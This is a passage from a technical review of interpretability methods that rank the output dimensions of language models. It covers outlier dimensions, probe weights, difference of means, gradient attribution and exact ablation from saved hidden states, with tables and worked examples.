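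### Eight models without their outliers

Macocco and colleagues gave eight language models 50,000 passages of 100 words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and checked whether each model's top prediction matched the next token. They pooled the absolute values of all last-layer coordinates across all passages and called the top 1% extreme. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its value was extreme for at least half of the passages. They found 4 to 38 outliers per model, out of 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions.

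They then set the outliers to zero. In the table, the z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the outliers exceed the average absolute value. The last column shows how many different tokens each model predicted before and after the removal.

| Model | Outliers | Mean z-score | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, outliers zeroed | Different tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 9.8 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 → 11,116 |
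| Mistral-7B | 28 | 9.6 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 → 7,098 |
| Llama-8B | 12 | 11.9 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 → 12,030 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 10.8 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 → 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 8.8 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 → 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 29.1 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 → 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 17.2 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 → 8,539 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 9.2 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 → 1,821 |

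Zeroing the outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B, 0.7% of the total, reduced the model's accuracy by a fifth. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions barely changed accuracy. If outliers also top the regression ranking in the models that Cho and colleagues tested, this could explain why removing dimensions from the highest-ranked down did so much damage from the start. It would not show whether the ranking is right about the bottom 30 or 40%, since outliers make up less than 1% of any model's dimensions.

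### How outliers favor frequent tokens

In the first five models in the table, the outliers raise the probability of common words. When Macocco and colleagues zeroed every dimension in Pythia-12B except the 36 outliers, the model predicted *the* for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and *a* for another 5,015. It was still right 4.7% of the time, because common words are often the correct answer.

To see how this works in the full model, they split each token's logit into the contribution from the outliers and the contribution from all other dimensions. When Pythia-12B predicted a common word such as *the*, the 36 outliers added about 5 to the word's logit, roughly as much as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. Adding 5 to a token's logit raises its odds about 150-fold against any token whose logit is unchanged.

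When a rarer word fits better than *the*, the other dimensions must outweigh the boost that the outliers give *the*. Macocco and colleagues looked at passages where Pythia-12B predicted *States*, and found that the outliers still raised *the* by about as much as usual but raised *States* only a little. The model predicted *States* because the other dimensions raised it by more than the outliers raised *the*. The results for the other four models were similar, so the researchers compare the outliers to a constant term that the remaining dimensions have to counterbalance.

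The regression score works best for a dimension whose effect is nearly the same everywhere. The score reflects only the constant part of a dimension's effect, and for such a dimension, that part accounts for most of the damage from zeroing it.

The same fact makes these dimensions easier to replace than the table suggests. If their push is constant, fixing each outlier at its mean should restore much of the accuracy lost by zeroing it, but Macocco and colleagues only report results for zeroing. The push is also not perfectly constant, because the values of many outliers rise or fall with the frequency of the token the model is about to predict.

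In the output embedding, many ordinary columns correlate strongly with token frequency, as the outliers do. These ordinary columns should still get low scores if the slopes estimate mean hidden states, because their coordinates are not extreme, but some could rank near the top if the slopes come from the Jensen gap. Comparing their scores with those of the outliers would therefore help show where the slopes come from.

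### Frequency in the output bias

In GPT-2, part of the constant push comes from the final normalization's bias vector. This bias is part of the mean hidden state, so a dimension with a large bias should get a high score unless the rest of its mean cancels it. The same seems to hold in Pythia-12B, where Macocco and colleagues found that 20 of the 39 unusually large entries in the bias belonged to outlier dimensions. Llama-8B has no such bias, and its outlier dimensions match the strongest output directions of the last feed-forward block, which writes to the hidden state just before the final normalization.

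Kobayashi and colleagues tested the effect of removing a constant bias by generating text with and without it and comparing the results with human text. In the smallest GPT-2, removing the bias cut MAUVE from 0.85 to 0.01. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 19.4 to 65.9. In GPT-2 XL, MAUVE fell only from 0.90 to 0.86 and perplexity rose from 11.4 to 12.1.

The bias contains no information about the context, yet removing it from the smallest model ruined the generated text. Cho and colleagues ran their removal test on the same model, so the top-scoring dimensions there might only keep the probabilities of common words high.

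### Frequency comes before the outliers

Cho and colleagues found that Pythia's output embeddings encode token frequency very early in training. Macocco and colleagues found that outlier dimensions appear later in Pythia-12B. After 500 training steps, the model had one outlier, and removing it left accuracy at 11.4%. But the model already predicted words such as *the*, *that* and *and* too often, and it used only 667 different tokens.

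Outliers became numerous at around 3,000 to 4,000 steps, and the model's dependence on them grew slowly. Removing them lowered accuracy by 0.4 points at step 4,000, 3.3 points at step 16,000 and 8.7 points at step 143,000, the end of training. Only 11 of the 38 outliers at step 4,000 were still outliers in the finished model.

A model can therefore learn which tokens are frequent without using outliers. Early in training, the regression might fit well with slopes spread over many dimensions, and the few very large slopes might appear only when the outliers do. Cho and colleagues suggested studying the training process to learn why the slopes are sparse. An easy next step would be to count the large slopes at each of the Pythia checkpoints they analyzed.

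### Large values with little effect

OPT-13B has the most extreme outlier dimensions of the eight models, but removing all four lowers its accuracy by only 0.2 points. Removing Gemma-9B's outliers lowers its accuracy by 0.4 points. A score that tracked mean activation would rank these dimensions at or near the top and greatly overstate their importance. Nobody has reported running the regression on either model, so this is also a prediction.

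In both models, the outliers together add almost nothing to the logits of the tokens they favor. For OPT-13B, Macocco and colleagues suggest that the outliers may cancel each other out. Another explanation is that each outlier's column in the output embedding holds almost the same number for every token, so the outlier hardly affects the predictions, however large its hidden-state value is.

Whether the score can be repaired depends on which of these explanations is correct. Standardizing the slopes would correctly give a flat column a low score, but it would not help with outliers that cancel each other, because each has a large effect when removed alone. Removing OPT-13B's four outliers one at a time would show which explanation is correct.

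*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) ran that kind of test on GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominated cosine similarity. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 dimensions accounted for 97% of the average similarity between random pairs of tokens. In XLNet, one dimension had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

They then zeroed one dimension at a time and averaged the KL divergence over 10,000 individual predictions. This measure captures damage in individual contexts, which the test by Cho and colleagues could miss. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated similarity had almost no effect.

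Cancellation between outliers can't explain this result, because the other outliers stayed in place. According to the cost formula, a last-layer coordinate with a large mean can have a tiny effect only if its output column barely varies across the tokens with high predicted probability. So the columns for GPT-2's rogue dimensions are probably nearly constant across those tokens. GPT-2 is one of the models Cho and colleagues scored, so some of its highest raw scores may belong to dimensions that its output layer hardly uses.

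Flat columns cause a second problem. Halving a column's spread doubles the standard error of its slope, so a nearly flat column can get a large slope by chance. Standardized slopes avoid this too. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend a similar correction for similarity measures, which shifts and rescales each hidden-state coordinate to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This brought the models' similarities closer to human judgments in nearly every layer.

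Stable-12B is a different kind of exception because its outliers, which matter more than those of any other model in the table, don't seem to promote common words. When Macocco and colleagues removed them, the model predicted far fewer different tokens and favored common ones more strongly, so the outliers may make common words less likely. The regression score ignores the sign of the slope, so it could still rank these dimensions correctly, even though the usual explanation of what outliers do would be wrong.

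### Why some coordinates stand out

Outliers depend on the choice of axes. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) rotated the hidden states of trained models, which removed the outliers without changing the output. Since the model's function doesn't require outliers on particular axes, something in training must favor those axes.

Adam is the main suspected cause, because it adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (1, 0.1). Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to those numbers. Adam's first step divides each number by its own size, so both weights move equally far. If we rotate the axes so that the first one lies along the gradient, Adam moves only along that axis. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike the step taken by gradient descent.

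In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) proved this for models that multiply two trained matrices and tested it on transformer attention layers. Singh started with pairs of models that computed the same function but whose attention weights differed by a rotation. The pairs remained equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training with Adam the products of their attention matrices differed by 56%.

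This dependence on axes seems to produce outliers. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained small GPT-2 models with different algorithms and measured kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and higher when a few values are extreme. It was 140 with Adam and about 3 with gradient descent. Gradient descent also produced a worse model, so the comparison alone is not conclusive. But the authors then built a version of Adam that works in randomly rotated axes, and it removed the outliers without hurting performance. (Rotation is not always harmless: *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam performs worse under certain random rotations.)

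Normalization also contributes to outliers. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) replaced the normalization layers with other stabilizing measures. The outliers shrank greatly, and performance matched that of standard transformers. The outliers also shrank when the researchers kept normalization but ran Adam in axes chosen to fit the gradients. They conclude that extreme outliers come from combining normalization with step sizes set separately for each coordinate.

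Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain what a model can gain from this combination in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. They found fixed dimensions with persistently large values in recent models including Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. The normalization in these models divides every value in a vector by the vector's root mean square, so one huge value makes all the others smaller. A learned weight then often shrinks the huge value too.

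For example, suppose a vector has 99 coordinates equal to 1 and one equal to 30. The root mean square is 3.16, so normalization reduces the ordinary coordinates to 0.32 and the large one to 9.5. If the learned weight for the large coordinate is 0.006, a value that Qiu and colleagues observed, multiplying by it reduces that coordinate to 0.06. Its column in the output embedding would then have little effect on the logits, and a low score would be appropriate. But zeroing the coordinate before normalization would make the other 99 about three times as large, and the differences between logits would grow by roughly the same factor.

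This may explain OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the only two of the eight models in which the last layer does not have many more outliers than the layers before it. Their outliers may be left over from some earlier function, such as rescaling. Training can neutralize a leftover value with a small normalization weight, as in the example, or with a flat column in the output embedding. The small weight leaves the dimension with a small mean and a low score, while the flat column leaves it with a large mean and a misleadingly high score.

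Researchers disagree about whether outliers are useful. *S2D* (2026) calls their size a preventable artifact of AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Qiu and colleagues found that a standard 2-billion-parameter model failed to train when its activations were capped at 100. In a similar model, small gates that directly rescale coordinates reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved predictions. These results are compatible because models seem to benefit from some way of rescaling, and outliers provide one when the design has no better one.

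Newer training algorithms may not remove the special axes from the output layer. Singh shows that Muon, a recent alternative to Adam, does not depend on the axes the way Adam does. But *MuonIO* (2026) points out that standard versions do not apply Muon's main update rule to the input embedding or the output layer.

If Adam is also responsible for the sparse regression slopes, a model trained in rotated axes should have slopes spread over many more dimensions, and the regression should fit just as well. But He and colleagues found that the vectors entering the output layer had similar kurtosis with and without the normalization layers, which they attribute partly to the task of predicting text. Both versions used AdamW, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the task from that of the training algorithm. Running the regression on the models that Kaul and colleagues trained with rotated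 Adam could separate the two.

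## Do classifier weights find the units a model uses?

Researchers ranked the units inside language models by the weights of a probe for years before Cho and colleagues scored output dimensions. A unit is one coordinate of a layer's activations, often called a neuron in the literature. Both methods fit a linear formula and rank by the size of its coefficients, but a probe predicts a label from outside the model, such as whether a word is a noun, while Cho and colleagues predict the model's own averaged probabilities. A probe's weights could therefore reliably show where a model stores information about nouns without reliably showing which units affect its output.

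*Predicting Concreteness and Imageability of Words Within and Across Languages* (Ljubešić, Fišer and Peti-Stantić, 2018) is the closest precedent in form and also used an outside label. It fitted human ratings of how concrete a word's meaning is to the 300 dimensions of the word's vector. The 80 dimensions with the largest coefficients accounted for half of the total coefficient size, and 150 dimensions accounted for 80%, so the paper concluded that many dimensions encode concreteness. But the vectors were not used to produce the ratings, so the coefficients could only show which dimensions contained information about concreteness.

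### Ranking units by weight mass

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, turned probe weights into a ranking method called linguistic correlation analysis. They recorded the activations of about 2,000 units in a translation model for each word of a text, then trained a linear classifier to predict the word's part of speech. Its loss function is

loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁·Σ|θ| + λ₂·Σθ²

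where θ stands for the classifier's weights. The λ₁ term pushes small weights to zero, which picks out individual units. The λ₂ term spreads weight over groups of correlated units, where the λ₁ term alone would tend to keep one and drop the rest. Using both is known as elastic-net regularization. Dalvi and colleagues set both λ's to 0.00001, which hardly affected accuracy.

The ranking method sorts the absolute weights for each label and takes units from the top until they hold a chosen share of the label's total, or "weight mass". The share starts small and increases, and units that qualify for any label at a smaller share rank higher. Suppose three units have weights of 6, 3 and 1 for nouns and 1, 1 and 8 for verbs. At a share of 50%, unit 1 qualifies through nouns and unit 3 through verbs. Unit 2 qualifies only when the share passes 60%.

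Dalvi and colleagues tested the ranking by keeping a tenth of the units and setting the classifier's other inputs to zero. They also retrained the classifier on the kept units. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on English parts of speech.

| Units kept | Same classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

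The 54-point gap in the middle column shows only that the classifier relies on the inputs to which it gives large weights, which is close to true by construction. Retraining shrinks the gap to 8.5 points, so even the lowest-ranked tenth contains most of the information. Much of that information may be the identity of the word, since always choosing a word's most common part of speech gives 91.6% accuracy.

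*Refit the Probe* (2026) examined newer pretrained models and found that deleting the direction a probe had identified did not remove the probed property. A small drop in accuracy after such a deletion may therefore mean only that the deletion was too narrow.

Neither column involves the translations themselves. Dalvi and colleagues looked for units that mattered for translation by training three models on different parts of their data and scoring each unit by its highest correlation with any unit in another model. They reasoned that separately trained models would share whatever the task requires. Zeroing the top 50 units in this ranking lowered BLEU, a 0 to 100 measure of overlap with human translations, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5 points.

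Zeroing units in the order of the probe rankings hurt translation less than starting from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than starting from the bottom. So the probes found units that mattered somewhat, but not the ones that mattered most. Dalvi and colleagues had expected this, because labeling parts of speech is a different task from translating.

### Two pitfalls

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identified two problems with this kind of work. Researchers usually judge a ranking by giving its top units to the probe that produced it, so a bad ranking can look good if the probe is good. They also look for encoded information, which a probe can decode, without checking whether the model uses it.

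Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings of the 768 units in each of several layers of multilingual BERT and XLM-R, two models trained to fill in missing words in many languages. The linear ranking sorts units by their average absolute probe weight across labels. They dropped the weight-mass procedure because it gives every label an equal share of the top places, even if one label depends on far fewer units. The Gaussian ranking uses a probe that models each label's activations as a bell-shaped distribution, and at each step it adds the unit that most improves the probe's predictions. The difference-of-means ranking uses no probe; it averages each unit's activation over the words with each label and sorts the units by how far apart the averages are.

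Antverg and Belinkov tested seven orders of units, taking each of three rankings top-first and bottom-first and adding a random order. They gave the first units in each order to a linear probe and a Gaussian probe, for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In almost half of the combinations, every top-first order beat the random order, which beat every bottom-first order.

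In the rest, accuracy often depended more on the probe than on the ranking. One probe could do better with a random or even reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. The Gaussian probe, for example, tended to memorize which words had which label, which raised its accuracy whatever units it received. With small sets of units, the linear probe also did better using the Gaussian ranking than using its own.

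### Zeroing and shifting

To find out which units the models used, Antverg and Belinkov changed the models' activations on English, Spanish and French text and looked at the predicted words. In multilingual BERT, they could usually zero about 400 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the error rate. The choice of ranking made little difference, and removing the lowest-ranked units first sometimes had a larger effect than removing the highest-ranked first.

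The figure for layers 7 and 12 is 26 to 39% of the units, close to the 30 to 40% of output dimensions that Cho and colleagues could remove. In BERT this tolerance depended little on the ranking, so a similar figure at the output layer is weak evidence that the regression chose the right dimensions. The comparison is loose, though, because Antverg and Belinkov changed only the words that had the attribute in question and did not hide any words, so BERT only had to reproduce a word it could see.

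They had much more success with shifting, which moves a unit's activation toward the average for another label:

new h[i] = h[i] + α[i]·(mean for new label − mean for old label)

The factor α[i] is 8 for the highest-ranked unit and falls to 0 for the lowest. A shift counts as successful if it changes the intended attribute and leaves the word's dictionary form unchanged, as when *makes* becomes *made*. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 units in the difference-of-means ranking succeeded for 37% of words and caused errors of any kind for 49%. Zeroing the same 50 units never succeeded and caused errors for 1%.

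The difference is partly due to strength, since a factor of 8 moves the top unit eight times the distance between the two averages. But zeroing can also fail when zero is an ordinary value for a unit. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found this with units selected for their response to English. Their average activation on English text was within about half a standard deviation of zero, and zeroing them did no detectable damage. Setting them to their average for other languages, about 1.5 standard deviations away, had the full effect.

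### Why the difference of means did better

Antverg and Belinkov tested shifting on 24 combinations in multilingual BERT. It worked best with the difference-of-means ranking in 19 of them and with the linear ranking in the other five. They conclude that the difference of means tends to pick units the model uses. Its advantage was smaller in XLM-R, where it had the higher success rate in 11 combinations, the linear ranking had the higher rate in eight, and the two tied in five.

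This test favors the difference-of-means ranking. The intervention shifts each unit by an amount that depends on the difference between the two averages. For an attribute with two values, the ranking puts the units with the largest differences first, so it selects the units that the intervention can move farthest. A fairer comparison would move every selected set by the same total distance.

Other work supports this conclusion with different methods. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that difference-of-means directions separated true from false statements about as accurately as other probes and had more effect on model outputs. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains this advantage using a distinction from Haufe and colleagues. A probe's weights give the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, so they can include suppressors, which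 only cancel noise. The difference of means gives the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

Mean differences can also be more stable than probe weights. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compared directions fitted to separate halves of the same data. In one test on English, agreement between the halves was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for probe weights.

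The choice between the two kinds of direction matters less when a concept is easy to separate. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), their average cosine similarity was 0.94 to 0.99 in three cases and 0.80 in the fourth, where the classes overlapped more.

### Later comparisons

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared six ranking methods on three models. They first showed that probe accuracy is a weak measure of a ranking's quality. In BERT, a part-of-speech classifier reached 81% accuracy with 30 random units and 92% with 100, against 91 to 95% with the top 30 units from four of the ranking methods. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) describes a similar problem in detecting factual errors, where the advantage of selected units over random ones was clearest in very small sets and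 shrank as the sets grew.

Fan and colleagues scored each method by how well its top units matched those of the other methods. The difference of means scored highest, sharing up to 66% of its top units with the elastic-net probe. The elastic-net probe's agreement with the consensus fell from 0.54 in BERT's sixth layer to 0.39 in its last, which they attribute to the last layer's highly correlated units. Agreement for the difference of means fell only from 0.55 to 0.52. But methods can agree on units that encode a property without affecting the model's output. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and skew the result.

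Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a model used the information a probe detected. They took a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B and split the activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few active features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

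Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the model's answer for 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random features flipped 1%. A large weight contributes little if the feature is rarely active, and the selection improved when Tiwari and colleagues also considered how active each feature was. Removing 16 features chosen this way flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best aligned with the weights.

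*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found an even larger difference in Llama 3.2 1B. Removing features that only the probe relied on never changed the model's top prediction, while removing features that only the logits relied on always did.

Probe weights can still be a good guide to the units a network uses when the network depends on the property that the probe predicts. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) used a linear probe to rank the units of a small network that estimates treatment effects. Removing the units with the largest coefficients changed the estimate considerably more than removing random or low-ranked units.

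### The Embedding Dimension Importance score

A more recent score combines a probe weight with two statistical tests. Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, generated 1,000 sentence pairs for each of several linguistic properties, such as "The box is on the counter" and "The box is not on the counter" for negation. They averaged the last-layer activations over each sentence in BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet, a related text encoder. Each dimension's Embedding Dimension Importance (EDI) score for a property is

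EDI = 0.6·(−log p) + 0.2·M + 0.2·R

with each term rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Here p is the p-value of a Wilcoxon test, which checks whether the dimension shifts in a consistent direction between the two sentences of a pair. M is the mutual information, or how much the dimension's value reveals about which sentence it came from. R is the size of the dimension's weight in a logistic classifier, or zero if the dimension did not survive a procedure that repeatedly drops the least useful ones.

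The EDI score depends less on a dimension's scale than the raw regression slope does. Multiplying a dimension by 20 changes neither the Wilcoxon test result nor the mutual information, which Karwa and Singh calculate from ranked groups of values. But a tiny shift that occurs in every pair gets a lower p-value than a large shift that occurs in most pairs. Statistical significance is also a poor guide to whether the model uses a dimension. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), one probe's direction was clearly significant, yet removing it did not change the model's behavior.

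Karwa and Singh tested the scores only by training new classifiers on the selected dimensions. In BERT, between 4 and 30 top dimensions were enough to reach 95% of full accuracy for every property except synonymy, which took 392. In GPT-2, a single dimension was enough for three properties, but the top dimensions were not very specific to one property. A classifier using the 25 best dimensions for negation also identified factuality (*is* versus *could be*) with 99.75% accuracy.

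Sentence length may be part of the reason, because both changes usually add a word. Properties that add words needed one to six dimensions in GPT-2, while tense, which usually doesn't, needed 76. (Definiteness is an exception, since replacing *the* with *a* adds no word and one dimension was still enough.)

The published version renames the measure "Embedding Dimension Impact", but Karwa and Singh leave ablation to future work. The score therefore measures the information a dimension encodes, and the effect of that information on the model's output is unknown.

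### What carries over to the output layer

Cho and colleagues' regression avoids the main weakness of probe weights, because a dimension can't get a high score merely by predicting a label that the model ignores. Its coefficients also differ in meaning, since a probe fits weights to activations, while the regression takes the output embedding's weights as inputs and its slopes should estimate average activations. The two therefore respond in opposite ways to rescaling. For example, if we halve a dimension's activations and double its output weights, the model's predictions stay the same, but an unpenalized probe's weight on that dimension doubles and the regression slope halves.

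In this respect the slope is closer to the difference of means, which also comes from average activations. But the evidence for the difference of means doesn't apply to the slope, because the two can rank dimensions in opposite orders. In the toy model, the hidden states after "kitten" and "puppy" differ only in dimension 2, so the difference of means ranks that dimension first. The regression gives it a slope of zero and ranks dimension 1 first. Shifting experiments like those of Antverg and Belinkov test the kind of importance that the slope doesn't measure.

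Their warning about confusing a probe with its ranking applies here. An R² of 0.89 shows that the regression predicts averaged probabilities well, but not that it ranks the dimensions correctly. Tiwari and colleagues improved a ranking based on weights by adding activations, which is relevant because a contribution to a logit is the product of a weight and an activation. The raw regression slope has the opposite gap, since it reflects activations but not the spread of the column's weights.

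Rankings are easier to check at the output layer than deeper in a model, because researchers can calculate the exact effect of removing any set of output dimensions and compare it with the regression scores. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), ablation rankings of single feed-forward units from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.06. The effect of removing 100 units together was typically about a tenth the size of their summed individual effects, and usually had the opposite sign.

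## How does the score compare with gradients, direct ablation and pruning measures?

Removing a component and rerunning the model shows what the component does, but a model has too many components to test them all this way. Most scoring methods therefore estimate the effects from gradients, activations or weights. At the output layer, however, anyone who has saved a model's hidden states can calculate the exact effect of removing each dimension without rerunning the model. So we should compare the regression score with this exact effect as well as with other estimates.

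### Gradient times activation

The simplest gradient method starts with the rate at which a token's log probability changes as h[i] rises. The token's logit rises by E[w,i] for each unit of h[i]. The logarithm of the softmax total rises by m, the average of column i with each token weighted by its predicted probability. The gradient is the difference, and multiplying it by h[i] gives the score:

gradient × activation = h[i]·(E[w,i] − m)

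*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) says that multiplying the gradient by the input converts sensitivity into an estimate of importance. Researchers usually apply this method to input embeddings, where it produces one score per dimension, and then merge the scores into one per word, as Ding and Koehn explain. At the output layer, we can keep the scores separate. A column that holds the same number for every token correctly gets a score of zero.

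In the toy model, after "The kitten grew into a", the scores for *cat* are 0.02 for dimension 1 and 0.24 for dimension 2. Removing dimension 1 lowers the log probability of *cat* by 0.27, and removing dimension 2 lowers it by 0.57, so both scores underestimate the effect of removal. The relative error is larger for dimension 1 because the softmax is saturated. *Yak* is so improbable that a small change in dimension 1 hardly affects the probabilities, but removing the dimension gives *yak* a quarter of the probability. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the general objection that gradients describe local sensitivity, which may not match the effect of a larger intervention.

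At the output layer we can calculate exactly what the gradient misses. If w is the token that actually comes next, removing dimension i changes the loss by

change in loss = h[i]·(E[w,i] − m) + KL

where KL is the damage to the prediction from the earlier cost formula. For dimension 2 and *cat*, this is 0.24 + 0.33 = 0.57. Gradient times activation is the part of the change that depends on which token comes next, and KL is the part that does not.

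In a well-trained model, the signed average of the gradient term is close to zero for every dimension, however important. After "kitten", dimension 2 scores 0.24 if the next token is *cat*, −1.76 if it is *dog* and −0.76 if it is *yak*. If these tokens follow as often as the model predicts, the average is exactly zero. Training also pushes the average over a whole corpus toward zero, because if it were positive for some dimension, slightly enlarging that column would reduce the loss, and if it were negative, slightly shrinking the column would.

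Squaring the gradient scores before averaging prevents the cancellation. If we draw the next token from the model's own predictions, half the average square is ½·h[i]²·v, which is approximately how much removing the dimension increases the expected loss.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) observed a related loss of information inside GPT-2. They trained probes to predict the sentiment of movie reviews from 32,768 sparse autoencoder features in layer 7, and used several methods to divide each probe's output among the features. They then measured how removing features changed the difference between the logits of *wonderful* and *awful*. With a linear probe, scores computed for a single review correlated at 0.14 with the signed effects of its active features, while scores averaged over many reviews correlated at −0.31.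 Averaging did not significantly change how well the scores predicted the absolute size of the effects.

Three attribution methods applied to a nonlinear probe had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but none correlated above 0.28 with the size of the effects when the researchers shifted features. Part of this gap probably arises because the scores explain the probe's output while the effects concern the model's own logits, so the result is not a fair estimate of how well gradients would do at the output layer. It does show that two importance scores can agree and still be wrong, so agreement between regression slopes and another approximate score would be weak evidence that the slopes are faithful.

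### What integrated gradients add

Integrated gradients reduce the saturation problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual hidden state. If the baseline is zero, the logits grow in proportion along the path, from all zeros to their final values. Only the predicted probabilities change the gradient, so the score is

integrated gradient = h[i]·(E[w,i] − m̄)

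where m̄ is the average of column i under the probabilities averaged along the path. For *cat*, the scores are 0.38 and 0.59, much closer to the effects of removal than the plain gradient scores were.

The two scores add up to 0.97, which is the rise in the log probability of *cat* from the baseline's 1 in 3 to 87.6%. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, calls this property completeness. The removal effects add up to 0.84, because each is measured by removing one dimension while the other remains. Integrated gradients are therefore useful for dividing up a total, but removal is a more direct measure of the effect of deleting one column.

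Logits are linear in the hidden state, so gradient times activation, integrated gradients and removal all give a dimension's exact contribution to a logit, E[w,i]·h[i], when the baseline is zero. The same holds for the difference between two logits, so contrastive explanations, which account for a model's preference for one token over another, are exact at the output layer. In the toy model, dimension 1 contributes 0 to the preference for *cat* over *dog*, and dimension 2 contributes 2.

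Bau Lab warns that the choice of baseline can change integrated gradients scores dramatically. If the baseline is the mean hidden state, a dimension's score reflects only departures from its mean. The regression slope should estimate that mean, which is exactly what integrated gradients would leave out.

### Exact removal from saved hidden states

Measuring the effect of removing part of a network usually requires running the model again. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ran each model on the same text with and without a given weight and compared the predictions at every position. The effects on the loss ranged over four orders of magnitude, and the smallest could not be distinguished from measurement noise. Each weight required its own run, so they tested a sample.

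We can ablate output dimensions without rerunning the model. Suppose we have saved the hidden state h and the logits at one position in GPT-2. To remove dimension i, we multiply column i of the output embedding by h[i] and subtract the result from the logits, which takes one product for each of the 50,257 tokens. Removing each of the 768 dimensions in turn takes about 39 million products, the same number as one multiplication by the output embedding. Computing a softmax for each dimension adds about 39 million exponentials. Rerunning the whole 124-million-parameter model 768 times would take roughly 95 billion products.

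Storage is not a serious obstacle either. The hidden states for Cho and colleagues' 1.1 million positions would fit in about 1.7 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and we could recalculate the logits when needed. The method also works for larger models. In the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, removing every output dimension once would add only about 5% to the multiplications in a normal run.

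The same calculation gives the KL divergence, the change in loss and the contexts in which the dimension matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim collected the positions that accounted for 90% of a weight's total KL divergence and asked a language model to describe what they had in common. Researchers could do the same for output dimensions. A regression slope is a single number per dimension, so it doesn't show where the dimension matters.

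If computing the exponentials takes too long, the effect of ablating dimension i can be approximated as ½·h[i]²·v, which requires only the mean and variance of each column under the model's prediction. Computing these takes two matrix-vector products the size of the output layer, or 77 million multiplications per position in GPT-2.

Even exact removal of one dimension at a time misses redundancy. Fukuhata and Kano (2025), in *Few Dimensions are Enough*, fine-tuned BERT on several classification tasks and then kept only two of the 768 coordinates in the vector that feeds the classifier. With the pair that did best on validation data, accuracy on sentiment fell only from 94.8% to 94.2%, and accuracy at recognizing duplicate questions fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 83.2% to 75.1%. Several different pairs did almost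 equally well. Removing one of these coordinates from the full vector would probably have little effect, even though it could do much of the work without most of the others. (Predicting one of 50,257 tokens needs many more dimensions than choosing between two or three labels.)

We can extend the approximation to groups of dimensions by averaging the earlier interaction term, h[i]·h[j] times the covariance of the two columns, across positions for every pair. GPT-2 would need 295,296 of these averages, including each dimension paired with itself. To estimate the damage from removing a group, we add up the entries for its pairs, counting pairs of different dimensions twice, and halve the total. Calculating the full table takes about 30 billion products per position, which is practical for a sample of a few thousand positions. The approximation becomes unreliable for large groups, but checking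 one group exactly takes only one output-layer multiplication per position.

### What the regression saves

The regression saves very little computation over exact removal if someone has to run the model anyway, because computing the averaged probabilities already produces the hidden states that exact removal uses. For GPT-2, a standard least-squares fit takes about 30 billion multiplications, mostly to calculate how the 768 embedding columns vary together. Removing every dimension separately at 768 positions takes the same number.

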